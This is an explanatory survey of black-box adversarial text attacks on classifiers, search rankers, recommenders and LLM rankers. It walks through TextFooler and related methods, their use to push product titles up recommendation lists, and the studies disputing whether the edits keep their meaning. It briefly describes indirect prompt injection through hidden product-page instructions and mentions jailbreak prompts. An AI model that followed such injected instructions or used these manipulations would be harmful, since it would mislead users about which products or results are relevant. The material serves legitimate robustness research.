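# Black-box text attacks on language models and their use to manipulate rankings and recommendations

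## What is a black-box text attack, and what kinds of systems does it target?

A black-box text attack rewords a text so that a language model gives the answer the attacker wants, and the attacker finds the new wording without seeing inside the model. Researchers built the first of these attacks against classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative. The classifier ran on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and rated the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive. An attack program called TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier rated the new phrase 100% negative, though hardly any human reader would take it for a complaint.

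The same kind of edit can move a product up a list. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used TextFooler to alter the titles of Amazon products and attack RecFormer, a recommender that picks items based on the words in their titles. Changing "Nutrition" to "Nourishment" in the title "Healthy Hair Nutrition Cleansing Conditioner" raised the share of users who had the conditioner in their top 50 recommendations from 3.2% to 14.4%. Adding the promotional words "fantastic loved" to the original title instead cut the share to 1.0%. This is one of six case studies in the paper's appendix, so it illustrates the effect but is weak evidence of its usual size.

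Both edited texts are adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a vocabulary for the field published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model already in use misclassify or misbehave. The modified input normally stays close to the original. The difference between the two versions is called the perturbation (here, a single word), and the model under attack is called the victim model. Vassilev and colleagues trace early cases to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and work on spam filters in 2004. They credit the name to Szegedy and colleagues, who studied image classifiers about a decade later.

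### Why text is harder to attack than images

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each one by an amount too small for the eye to notice. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on attacking search rankings, recounts the best-known case, in which faint noise made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. An attacker with access to the model can compute its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel.

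Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change text by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, no word lies a hundredth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". Some early attacks computed the ideal small change anyway and then substituted the nearest real word, but according to Wu and colleagues this tended to produce nonsensical text.

The other difficulty is that readers can see the edit. A single changed pixel in an image is hard to notice, but a changed word is visible, and a badly chosen one, such as an added "not", reverses the meaning. So attackers usually look for an edit that nobody would find odd. Some character-level edits are exceptions because they are nearly invisible. Swapping a Latin letter for a lookalike from another alphabet changes the text the computer receives but almost nothing on the screen. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues,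 2024) describes an attack with unusual character encodings that succeeded against search engines on a copy of Simple Wikipedia.

The attacker therefore works by trial and error, generating candidate edits, discarding any that break the rules, and keeping those that help. Morris and colleagues formalise this process as a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and perplexity

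To automate the search, a program needs a way to check whether an edit keeps the meaning and reads naturally. Papers on these attacks often use three tools for this.

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but in a simplified version with two, "perfect" might be (4, 3), "spotless" (3, 4) and "rusty" (−3, 4).

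Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. To calculate it, you multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the toy example, "perfect" and "spotless" score 24/25, or 0.96, while "perfect" and "rusty" score 0. Other programs turn whole sentences into lists of numbers, and the same formula compares an edited sentence with its original.

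Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every word in a sentence a one-in-ten chance of coming next, the perplexity is 10. The perplexity of a text of *N* words is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability of word *i* given the words before it. "Little People Fun Park" should score lower than "Little Inhabitants Fun Park" because it is more predictable.

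These are rough stand-ins for human judgement. Zhang and colleagues set TextFooler to accept a replacement word only if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.6. Under that rule, a toy called "Fisher-Price Fun-2-Learn Smart Tablet" became a "Canny Table", and its exposure rate (the share of users with the item in their top recommendations) rose from 0.8% to 7.7%. A shopper would notice the change from a tablet to a table. By the ordinary definition, this edit should hardly count as an adversarial example, since it changes what the title says is for sale.

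Product titles have high perplexity even before they are edited, because they are strings of brand names and sizes. In the same experiments, the original beauty titles had an average perplexity of 612, which rose to 961 after synonym swaps and 2,262 after deliberate typos. The original toy titles averaged 4,060, and synonym swaps lowered that to 3,702. A perplexity figure therefore means little without the figure for the unedited text.

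### Four kinds of system

**Text classifiers**, such as sentiment classifiers and spam filters, assign a label to a text, usually with a probability for each possible label. The attacker wants to change the label, and whether the attack succeeds doesn't depend on any other text.

**Neural ranking models** give each document a score for its relevance to a search query, and the search engine sorts the documents by score. If three pages score 7.1, 6.8 and 3.0 for "conditioner for dry hair", they appear in that order, and the second page needs only a small gain to come first. As Liu and colleagues explain, search engines usually work in two stages because scoring millions of documents this carefully would take too long. A fast retrieval step picks a small set of candidates, and a slower model puts them in order. An attacker may target either stage, but a page that isn't retrieved never reaches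 the ranking model, even if it would have scored well there.

Term spamming, the traditional way to game search engines, fills a page with the keywords that users type. Wu and colleagues present their word-substitution attack as a new type of web spam. According to Liu and colleagues, an established kind of spam detector can only catch edits that add query terms, which a synonym swap need not do.

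**Recommenders that read item text** work without a query. They take what a user has bought or liked, plus a set of candidate items, and score how likely the user is to want each one. Older recommenders relied mostly on identification numbers and learned from who bought what, so an attacker could gain little by rewording a title. Newer ones rely on titles and descriptions, which helps them handle products they haven't seen before but also lets sellers influence the scores by changing the text. Zhang and colleagues attacked four recommenders, including RecFormer and TALLRec. RecFormer takes the titles of a user's past purchases as one long sequence of words and can rank a whole catalogue. TALLRec puts the titles into a written question about whether the user would enjoy one particular product, and a language model answers "Yes" or "No".

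**LLM rankers** are large language models, often the same ones people chat with, that take a request and a list of candidates and write out an ordering. For example, when a shopper asks an assistant for a conditioner, the software pastes ten product listings into the model's prompt, and the model writes a numbered list, perhaps with reasons. Unlike TALLRec, which handles one product per question, an LLM ranker has all the listings in its prompt at once, so the wording of one listing may also affect where its rivals are ranked. The user sees ordinary text, with no score behind each place.

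### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim model. From most to least, the attacker may have the weights, the scores, the rank positions only, or no feedback at all. An attack that uses the weights is a white-box attack, and everything below that level is black-box. (Some authors add "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the model's design without its weights.)

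Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can compute gradients. A researcher who downloads an open model has them, as does an engineer at the company that runs the system. A seller or web publisher does not, unless the platform runs a public model unchanged.

An attacker who can see a model's scores can measure the effect of each edit and tell a slightly helpful word from a useless one. Commercial classification services sometimes return these scores to any paying customer, but for rankings and recommendations, mostly only researchers have them. Zhang and colleagues tested each trial title by running the recommender for a random tenth of the users, about 2,200 people in their beauty data, and TextFooler took about 104 queries per product there. A seller might see view counts for a listing, but those change for many other reasons, and nobody outside the platform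 can rerun the recommender for two thousand shoppers a hundred times.

A web publisher can find a page's rank position by typing a query and looking for the page in the results, and a marketplace seller can do the same with the site's search box. Wu and colleagues designed their attack to use only rank positions because most real search engines reveal nothing more, and even then only for the top of the list. This feedback is coarse because an edit may raise a page's hidden score without moving it past the page above, and the publisher then learns nothing from the edit. Attacks that use only rank positions are called decision-based, and those that use scores are called score-based.

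At the lowest level of access, the attacker cannot query the model before submitting the final text. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, treats this as a separate case. A seller facing a personalised recommender is close to this position, because they can see their own recommendations but not those of the shoppers they hope to reach. Zhang and colleagues also concede that large live recommenders are hard to query. Such an attacker can edit by rule of thumb, or can practise on a surrogate model that stands in for the victim and hope that the edits also work on the victim. Attackers who do see rankings often use a surrogate too. They collect ranked lists from the victim, train the surrogate to imitate them, and compute gradients on the surrogate. This still counts as a black-box attack, because the gradients come from the attacker's own model.

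Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that less access should never make the best possible attack stronger. A particular method, however, may do worse with more information. In their experiments with prompts that get a chat model to comply with harmful requests, using gradients to choose candidate edits lowered the success rate against one defended model from 88.0% to 42.7% within the same number of steps. Trial and error, which is all a black-box attacker has, can therefore be a good way to search.

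### Shilling and prompt injection

Two other ways to manipulate these systems are easy to confuse with text attacks.

Shilling is the traditional attack on recommenders. The attacker creates fake users who give the target item high ratings and also rate other items to pass for ordinary customers. The recommender changes when it later trains on those ratings. Vassilev and colleagues class attacks on training data as poisoning, and attacks that alter the input to a finished model as evasion. Rewriting a title is evasion. The seller needs no fake accounts, and restoring the old title should undo the effect because the model has not changed. Title edits also act on a different part of the system, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found fake profiles much weaker than title edits against recommenders that read text. In research on search engines, however, "corpus poisoning" means planting documents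 for the engine to find, which does not affect the model's training.

Prompt injection puts instructions into content that a model will process. For example, a product page might contain a line, invisible to shoppers, that tells any AI assistant to list this product first. This is called indirect prompt injection when the instruction arrives through a web page or document rather than from the user. Vassilev and colleagues attribute it to generative models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and one use they list is getting a chatbot to recommend fraudulent products. A sentiment classifier or a neural ranking model does not follow written instructions, so it scores an order to rank something first as it would any other text. Text can still manipulate such models without giving an instruction, as the word "Nourishment" did with RecFormer. The distinction is less clear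 for LLM rankers, because a description that calls a shampoo "the first choice for dry hair" is advertising to a person but may affect the model much as an order would.

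## How do word-substitution attacks fool a text classifier?

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text until the classifier gives the text a different label. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate that a text of *W* words, with *T* possible replacements for each word, has (*T* + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word film review with ten replacements per word, that is about 670 billion billion. This is far too many to test, so an attack needs a way to find one that changes the label after testing very few of them.

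### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues built their TextAttack software around four parts that these attacks share. The goal function tests whether an attack has succeeded and usually scores how close a failed attempt came. With a classifier, any wrong label normally counts as success (an untargeted attack), but some attackers want a specific label (a targeted attack). The constraints are rules that the edited text must satisfy, such as a limit on how many words may change. The transformation produces candidate edits, for example by looking up synonyms. The search method determines which candidates to try and which to keep.

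Because the parts are separate, a researcher can replace one without changing the others. For example, they can adapt TextFooler to attack a translation program by changing only the goal function. The table below describes eight of the 16 attacks in TextAttack. All eight try to make the classifier give any wrong label and leave stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") unchanged.

| Attack | Candidate edits | Main constraints | Search method |
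|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest words in a word embedding | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts for the position | Sentence similarity, share of words changed | Greedy, most important words first |
| BAE | Words that BERT predicts for the position | Sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
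| PWWS | Synonyms in the WordNet dictionary | None | Greedy, most important words first |
| Genetic attack (Alzantot and colleagues) | Nearest words in a word embedding | Share of words changed, word similarity, perplexity | Genetic algorithm |
| Particle swarm | Words with matching units of meaning in the HowNet database | None | Particle swarm optimisation |
| DeepWordBug | Inserted, deleted, swapped or substituted characters | Number of characters changed | Greedy, most important words first |
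| TextBugger | Inserted, deleted, swapped or substituted characters | Sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |

### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, a score-based attack, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It ranks words by how much they affect the victim model's prediction, then replaces them in that order, starting with the most important.

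To rank the words, it deletes each one in turn and measures how far the score of the correct label falls. If *F*(*X*) is that score for the full text *X*, the importance of a word *w* is

*I*(*w*) = *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* without *w*)

If deleting the word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the amount by which the new label's score rose. With only two labels, this doubles the word's importance score, because one label gains whatever the other loses. The program then drops stop words from the ranking, since replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

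Starting with the most important word, it goes through these steps:

1. It finds the 50 nearest words in a word embedding and keeps those with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.7.
2. It removes any that are a different part of speech, so that a verb can't replace a noun.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how similar the new sentence is to the old one. If the similarity is too low, it drops the candidate.
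4. It sends each surviving version to the victim model. If any of them gets a wrong label, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most and moves to the next word.

For the first step, TextFooler uses a counter-fitted word embedding, adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. An ordinary embedding would work poorly because "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and so get similar lists of numbers.

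Here is a short example with invented scores. Suppose a classifier rates "A charming and funny film" 94% positive. TextFooler deletes each word and gets these results:

| Deleted word | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| charming | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| and | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| funny | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| film | 0.92 | 0.02 |

So far the attack has used six queries, one for the full sentence and five for the deletions. "A" and "and" are stop words, which leaves "charming", "funny" and "film", in that order.

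Suppose four replacements for "charming" pass the filters, and the classifier's positive scores are 0.95 for "delightful", 0.92 for "lovely", 0.70 for "cute" and 0.62 for "quaint". None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps the lowest-scoring word, "quaint", and moves on to "funny". Three replacements pass the filters, with scores of 0.55 for "amusing", 0.47 for "humorous" and 0.41 for "comical". The last two change the label to negative. If the sentence encoder rates "humorous" closer to the original, TextFooler chooses it, even though "comical" lowered the score further. The final text is then "A quaint and humorous film", which the classifier scores as 53% negative. The two replacements took seven queries, bringing the total to 13, and "film" did not need to be replaced.

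This is a greedy search, which takes the best available step and never goes back. TextFooler therefore won't find a combination of words in which "cute" would have worked better than "quaint".

### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked classifiers built on BERT and on two older kinds of neural network, using 1,000 test texts from each dataset. On long film reviews from IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 words in an average review of 215, and used 1,134 queries per review. On short film reviews of about 20 words, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack changed 16.7% of the words, or about three, and used 166 queries per review. It can have used only about 20 of those queries to test deletions, so most of them tested replacements.

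These results are now history, since BERT is small and old by current standards. The next section deals with newer models.

The averages also don't show differences between labels. A fake-news detector's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%, but Jin and colleagues found that it was easy to make a real article look fake to the detector and much harder to make a fake one look real, which is what someone spreading fake news would need to do.

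The edited texts also failed to fool other models reliably. When Jin and colleagues gave the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to the two older networks, those networks still classified 84% and 85% correctly. An attacker who developed edits on a surrogate model would have gained little here. The edits transferred better in textual entailment, where a model has to say whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the other two models got 58% and 55% right.

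### Why a near-synonym changes the label

Word-substitution attacks work partly because they replace common words with rare ones, which the classifier has had few examples to learn from. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) counted how often the original and replacement words appeared in the classifier's training data. In AG News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, the median word that TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times and the median replacement 18 times. In Yelp reviews, the figures were 4,240 and 19.

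The replacements also tended to be words more typical of a wrong topic. About 67% of the replaced AG News words were relatively most common in the correct topic, compared with 25% of the replacements. Hauser and colleagues remark that it would be unsurprising if such swaps fooled a simple program that only counted words. BERT was supposed to do better by taking each word's context into account.

The results are less consistent on how much the order in which words are replaced matters. When Jin and colleagues replaced words at random, BERT's accuracy on short reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they chose words by importance. But they held the share of changed words fixed, so the random attack couldn't make up for poor choices by changing more words. Yoo and colleagues let the random attack keep changing words. In one of their tests on Yelp reviews, random order succeeded 53.9% of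 the time, and ranking words by the effect of deleting them succeeded 54.3% of the time. With a different source of synonyms, the rates were 72.3% and 91.9%. Ranking seems to help most when the attacker can change only a few words.

### Other sources of replacement words

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a large database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. It also ranks words differently: according to Yoo and colleagues, it multiplies a word's importance by the largest gain that any replacement for that word achieves. An important word with no useful synonym therefore ranks lower. However, PWWS has to test the replacements for every word before it can start substituting, and this sometimes took more queries than a full greedy search.

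WordNet and word embeddings each suggest a fixed set of replacements for a word, whatever sentence it appears in. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the sentence. BERT is a masked language model, which means it was trained to fill in hidden words. The attack uses the words suggested by one copy of BERT to try to fool another copy trained as a classifier.

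BERT-Attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but covers each word with a blank marker instead of deleting it. It then gives the sentence, with all the original words visible, to the first copy of BERT and takes the most probable words at each position. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might suggest "dog", which fits equally well but means something else. Leaving the words visible also lets BERT produce candidates for the whole text in one pass. Generating these candidates requires no queries to the victim model.

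On the IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 11.4%, slightly lower than TextFooler did. It changed 4.4% of the words and needed 454 queries, compared with TextFooler's 1,134. In one review, it replaced "highly" with "inordinately" in "I highly recommend it", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative.

A word that fits the context can still have the wrong meaning. "The food was good" and "the food was bad" are both fluent, and BERT's predictions do not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. In BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues filtered out antonyms only when they attacked sentiment classifiers, and they acknowledge that the remaining candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words. The attack's other safeguards are weak. It may change up to 40% of the words, and Hauser and colleagues report that it accepts a sentence similarity as low as 0.2. BAE,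 which also uses BERT's suggestions, requires about 0.94. In Hauser and colleagues' tests on AG News, BERT-Attack succeeded 79% of the time and BAE 14%.

### Misspelling words on purpose

DeepWordBug and TextBugger mostly change characters instead of looking for synonyms. They may insert, delete or replace a character, or swap two neighbours, so that "perfect" becomes "perfcet". BERT-type models split an unfamiliar string into fragments, and the fragments of "perfcet" have little connection to praise. A human reader easily corrects the typo. The original TextBugger also replaced whole words, as Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) note in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*.

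Character-level attacks don't need to find a synonym that fits the word's sense, so the meaning survives as long as the reader can work out the word. They usually limit edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the old and new text. In tests that Morris and colleagues ran with TextAttack, DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, succeeded against BERT on 78% of short reviews, compared with 89% for TextFooler. On AG News, the figures were 61% and 80%.

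People spot the typos in character attacks easily, and a spelling checker can often undo them. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) excludes character attacks for these reasons. Still, a few typos may not look suspicious in an online review, where people make them anyway.

### What a more thorough search gains

A greedy attack works on a single version of the text, while beam search keeps several, perhaps the best eight, and tries further changes to each. The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot et al., 2018), a population-based method, also combines changes from different versions. It starts with a population of altered texts, each with a different change. It scores them, picks pairs with a preference for the more successful ones, and mixes their replacements to make new texts. It then makes another change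 to each new text and repeats the process. If one text has a useful change in its first sentence and another has one in its last, a text that combines them may have both.

Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population of texts, but it mixes each text with the best version of that text found so far and with the best text in the whole population.

It used to be hard to tell how much these methods helped, because each new attack tended to change the search method and the constraints together. Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods on the same candidates and constraints. These are their results against BERT when the replacements came from a word embedding with a strict similarity limit of 0.9:

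| Search method | Yelp reviews: success | Yelp reviews: queries | Short film reviews: success | Short film reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 17.0% | 29 |
| Beam search, 8 versions | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

On Yelp, particle swarm gained 13.5 percentage points over the ranked greedy search but used about a hundred times as many queries. On short reviews, the three thorough methods did equally well, and beam search used by far the fewest queries. Thorough search also finds solutions with fewer changes. On Yelp, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.9% for the ranked greedy search. Yoo and colleagues recommend the greedy method for long texts or limited time, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

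The choice of candidate words mattered far more. When Yoo and colleagues took replacements from HowNet, without the limit on word similarity, the same greedy search succeeded on 91.9% of Yelp reviews instead of 33.7%. An attack may therefore have a higher success rate because it allows more substitutions, not because its search method is better.

Singh and colleagues describe a genetic attack called GAversary, which in its best case cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. But GAversary changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, and it has no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning.

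### Do the edited texts keep their meaning?

An attack on a classifier succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the edited text. If the edit turns a positive review into a negative one, "negative" is the correct label and the attack has failed.

The papers that introduced these attacks reported that their edits passed this test. Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers to judge 100 edited film reviews. Their labels for the original and edited reviews agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity score was 0.91 out of 1. Alzantot and colleagues also reported that people classified the edited texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. For BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues used three judges, who labelled 85% of edited IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals. On an entailment task, however, they labelled 90% of the originals correctly but only 70%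 of the edited texts.

*Elephant in the Room*, a 2020 evaluation of several attacks, found that most attacks fooled the classifier, but that the edited language was often unnatural and the original label often no longer fitted. Later that year, several of the people behind TextAttack published a more detailed criticism, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which tested TextFooler and the genetic attack. For each combination of attack and dataset, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts that had fooled the classifier. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw the original and edited passages side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

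TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the 4, or "agree", that Morris and colleagues had set as the minimum for a valid attack. A grammar checker also found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Some of the edits are absurd, such as TextFooler's change from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". TextFooler also got a negative review classified as positive by changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", but the new label is arguably correct because the edit changed the meaning.

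One likely reason the earlier judges objected so little is the question they were asked. Jin and colleagues asked whether two texts were similar, and people tend to say yes when two passages share nearly all their words. Hauser and colleagues add that few judges will search two long documents for a handful of changes.

Hauser and colleagues asked workers to rate, from 1 to 7, whether individual word replacements preserved the meaning. For each of four attacks, they showed workers 100 pairs of words on their own and another 100 within a passage of about 11 words. In context, TextFooler averaged 3.47, PWWS 2.70, BERT-Attack 2.55 and BAE 1.85. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree".

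From these ratings they estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks are invalid. This is the most quoted figure in the dispute, and nobody obtained it by reading whole texts. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it is valid. If a fraction *q* of replacements are valid, and each is independent of the others, then a text with *i* replacements is valid with probability *qⁱ*. They average this over the number of replacements that each attack makes:

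*P*(valid) ≈ Σ *p*(*i*) *qⁱ*

where *p*(*i*) is the share of attacks with *i* replacements. With *q* at 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about 6% and a text with three has about 1%.

The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. Hauser and colleagues argue that this assumption probably makes their estimate of the share of valid texts too high, since several acceptable changes may add up to an unacceptable one. But it could also make the estimate too low, because some texts may be easy to edit well and others impossible. Suppose 48% of replacements were valid in half the texts and none were valid in the other half. The average would still be 24%, but about 12% of texts with two replacements would be valid instead of 6%. The ratings are good evidence that most replacements are poor, but much weaker evidence that 96% or more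 of the finished texts are invalid.

#### Where the bad replacements come from

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) traces the problem to the lists of candidate replacements. WordNet gives separate synonyms for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" could become "commend", but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to another sense, as in recommending that someone stay at home. PWWS combines the synonyms for all the senses. Chiang and Lee found that, of 26,600 replacements PWWS made in news items, 20.2% matched the sense of the original word and 75.4% came from a different sense.

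The other sources looked even worse. Of 30 candidates from the kind of embedding TextFooler uses, an average of 1.2 were WordNet synonyms in any sense, and only 0.2 were synonyms in the right sense. Lists from BERT had even fewer synonyms and occasionally included an antonym. These counts probably understate the number of usable words, since WordNet doesn't list every word that would be acceptable in a given sentence. TextFooler later filters out some of the bad candidates, but an attack that starts with a list like this depends heavily on its filters.

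#### What happens under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed that the meaning survived. They asked workers to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages at different levels of similarity, and chose minimums of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also rejected any edit that added a grammatical error. Success against BERT fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset:

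| Dataset | Success with original rules | Success with strict rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI entailment | 94.5% | 7.2% | not tested | not tested |
| MNLI entailment | 95.1% | 14.8% | not tested | not tested |

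The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it while keeping the other strict rules raised success on Yelp from 5.3% back up to 74.6%. Removing the grammar check instead raised it only to 5.8%.

The original rules were also looser than they looked. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, but both Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues describe it as 0.5. Hauser and colleagues also found a loophole in the sentence check. After each replacement, TextFooler compares the new text with the previous version rather than the original, so a text can drift far from the original through small changes that each pass. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original without changing the thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. With minimums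 of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

Loose constraints also explain why TextFooler appeared to beat the genetic attack. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, but the two attacks had different constraints. When Morris and colleagues compared them under the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% versus 91.1% under TextFooler's constraints, and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones), but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

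#### A larger test with readers

The largest of these human studies is by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who surveyed 378 people on nine word-based attacks. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Participants labelled each text positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They also saw some edited texts beside the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4. These are the results for six of the attacks:

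| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

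The results support both sides of the dispute. Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as unedited ones, with no statistically significant difference. So when TextFooler changes a sentiment classifier's answer, the correct label usually has not changed, and the classifier is wrong. But readers also found that the texts had lost much of their meaning, and they suspected that most had been altered. Readers labelled BAE's texts only slightly more accurately than chance. BAE sets a very strict minimum for sentence similarity, but this evidently does little to preserve meaning.

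The best defence of these attacks is that attackers have different needs, and Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves say that the right test depends on the situation. A troll who wants to get an insult past a filter needs readers to recognise it as an insult, but may not care if the grammar is odd. Morris and colleagues give the example of people sharing illegal copies of documents, whose readers know the text has been altered and don't mind. But a fake review or a phishing email fails if it looks strange, so the success rates of 80% or 90% in the original papers far overstate how often the attacks would work for those purposes.

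Some attacks still satisfy even the strict rules. In one example from Morris and colleagues, a reviewer advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify the review as positive.

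## How do paraphrase attacks work, and do newer language models resist them?

A paraphrase attack rewrites a whole sentence to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that mostly changed the grammar of a sentence and kept its words. A sentiment classifier correctly labelled the film review "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as negative, but labelled it positive after the program changed it to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

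Rewriting whole sentences gives an attacker many more versions to choose from than swapping words does, because the attacker can also move, split or merge clauses. The result can also read better, because a program that writes the whole sentence can choose words that fit together, while TextFooler and similar word-swapping attacks leave odd synonyms that make readers suspicious.

Paraphrasing gives the attacker less control over meaning than swapping words. A word-swap attack can compare each new word with the one it replaced, but a paraphrase may have no matching word, and it can drop a "not" or a whole clause. The attacker also loses the word importance scores that guide TextFooler. Because a paraphrase changes many things at once, the attacker learns little from a failed attempt about which change helped. Attackers therefore usually write several complete versions and test each one.

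### Changing the grammar or the style

Iyyer and colleagues' program learned to paraphrase from over 50 million pairs of English sentences with the same meaning. Two of the colleagues, Wieting and Gimpel, had already made the pairs from a collection of matching Czech and English texts. A translation program had turned the Czech sentences into English, which gave each original English sentence a partner with slightly different wording. Iyyer and colleagues used a parser to label each sentence's grammar, then trained a neural network to turn a sentence into its partner when given the partner's grammatical structure.

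To attack a classifier, the program starts from a template that gives only the top levels of a sentence's structure, such as a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One network fills in the rest of the structure and another writes the sentence. Iyyer and colleagues picked ten templates at random from the 20 most common, discarded any paraphrase that shared too few words with the original or scored too low on similarity of meaning, and gave the rest to the classifier. The program did not use the classifier's answers to write the paraphrases, and the attack succeeded if the classifier mislabeled any of them.

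The grammar-based paraphrases caused the model to misclassify 41.8% of the film reviews, compared with 20.2% for paraphrases made by translating the reviews into Czech and back. Crowdworkers labelled 100 of the successful paraphrases from each method, and gave 77.1% of the grammar-based ones the same label as the original review. Some templates don't suit a given sentence. For example, the program turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

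Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, changed the style instead. They used STRAP, a program built on the language model GPT-2. STRAP first puts a sentence into plain wording, then rewrites it in a chosen style. The five styles were Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. The attack tests the rewrites on the victim model and, if several succeed, keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. If none succeeds, it generates new rewrites in the same styles, up to a limit of 50 queries.

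On short film reviews, the style attack fooled BERT 91.5% of the time, compared with 52.8% for Iyyer and colleagues' method under the same query limit. Its texts were also more fluent, with an average perplexity of 229 against 553. It succeeded less often on news topics (58.4%) and hate speech (51.3%). Qi and colleagues suspect that hate speech is harder because the classifier relies on particular abusive words, which are difficult to remove by paraphrasing.

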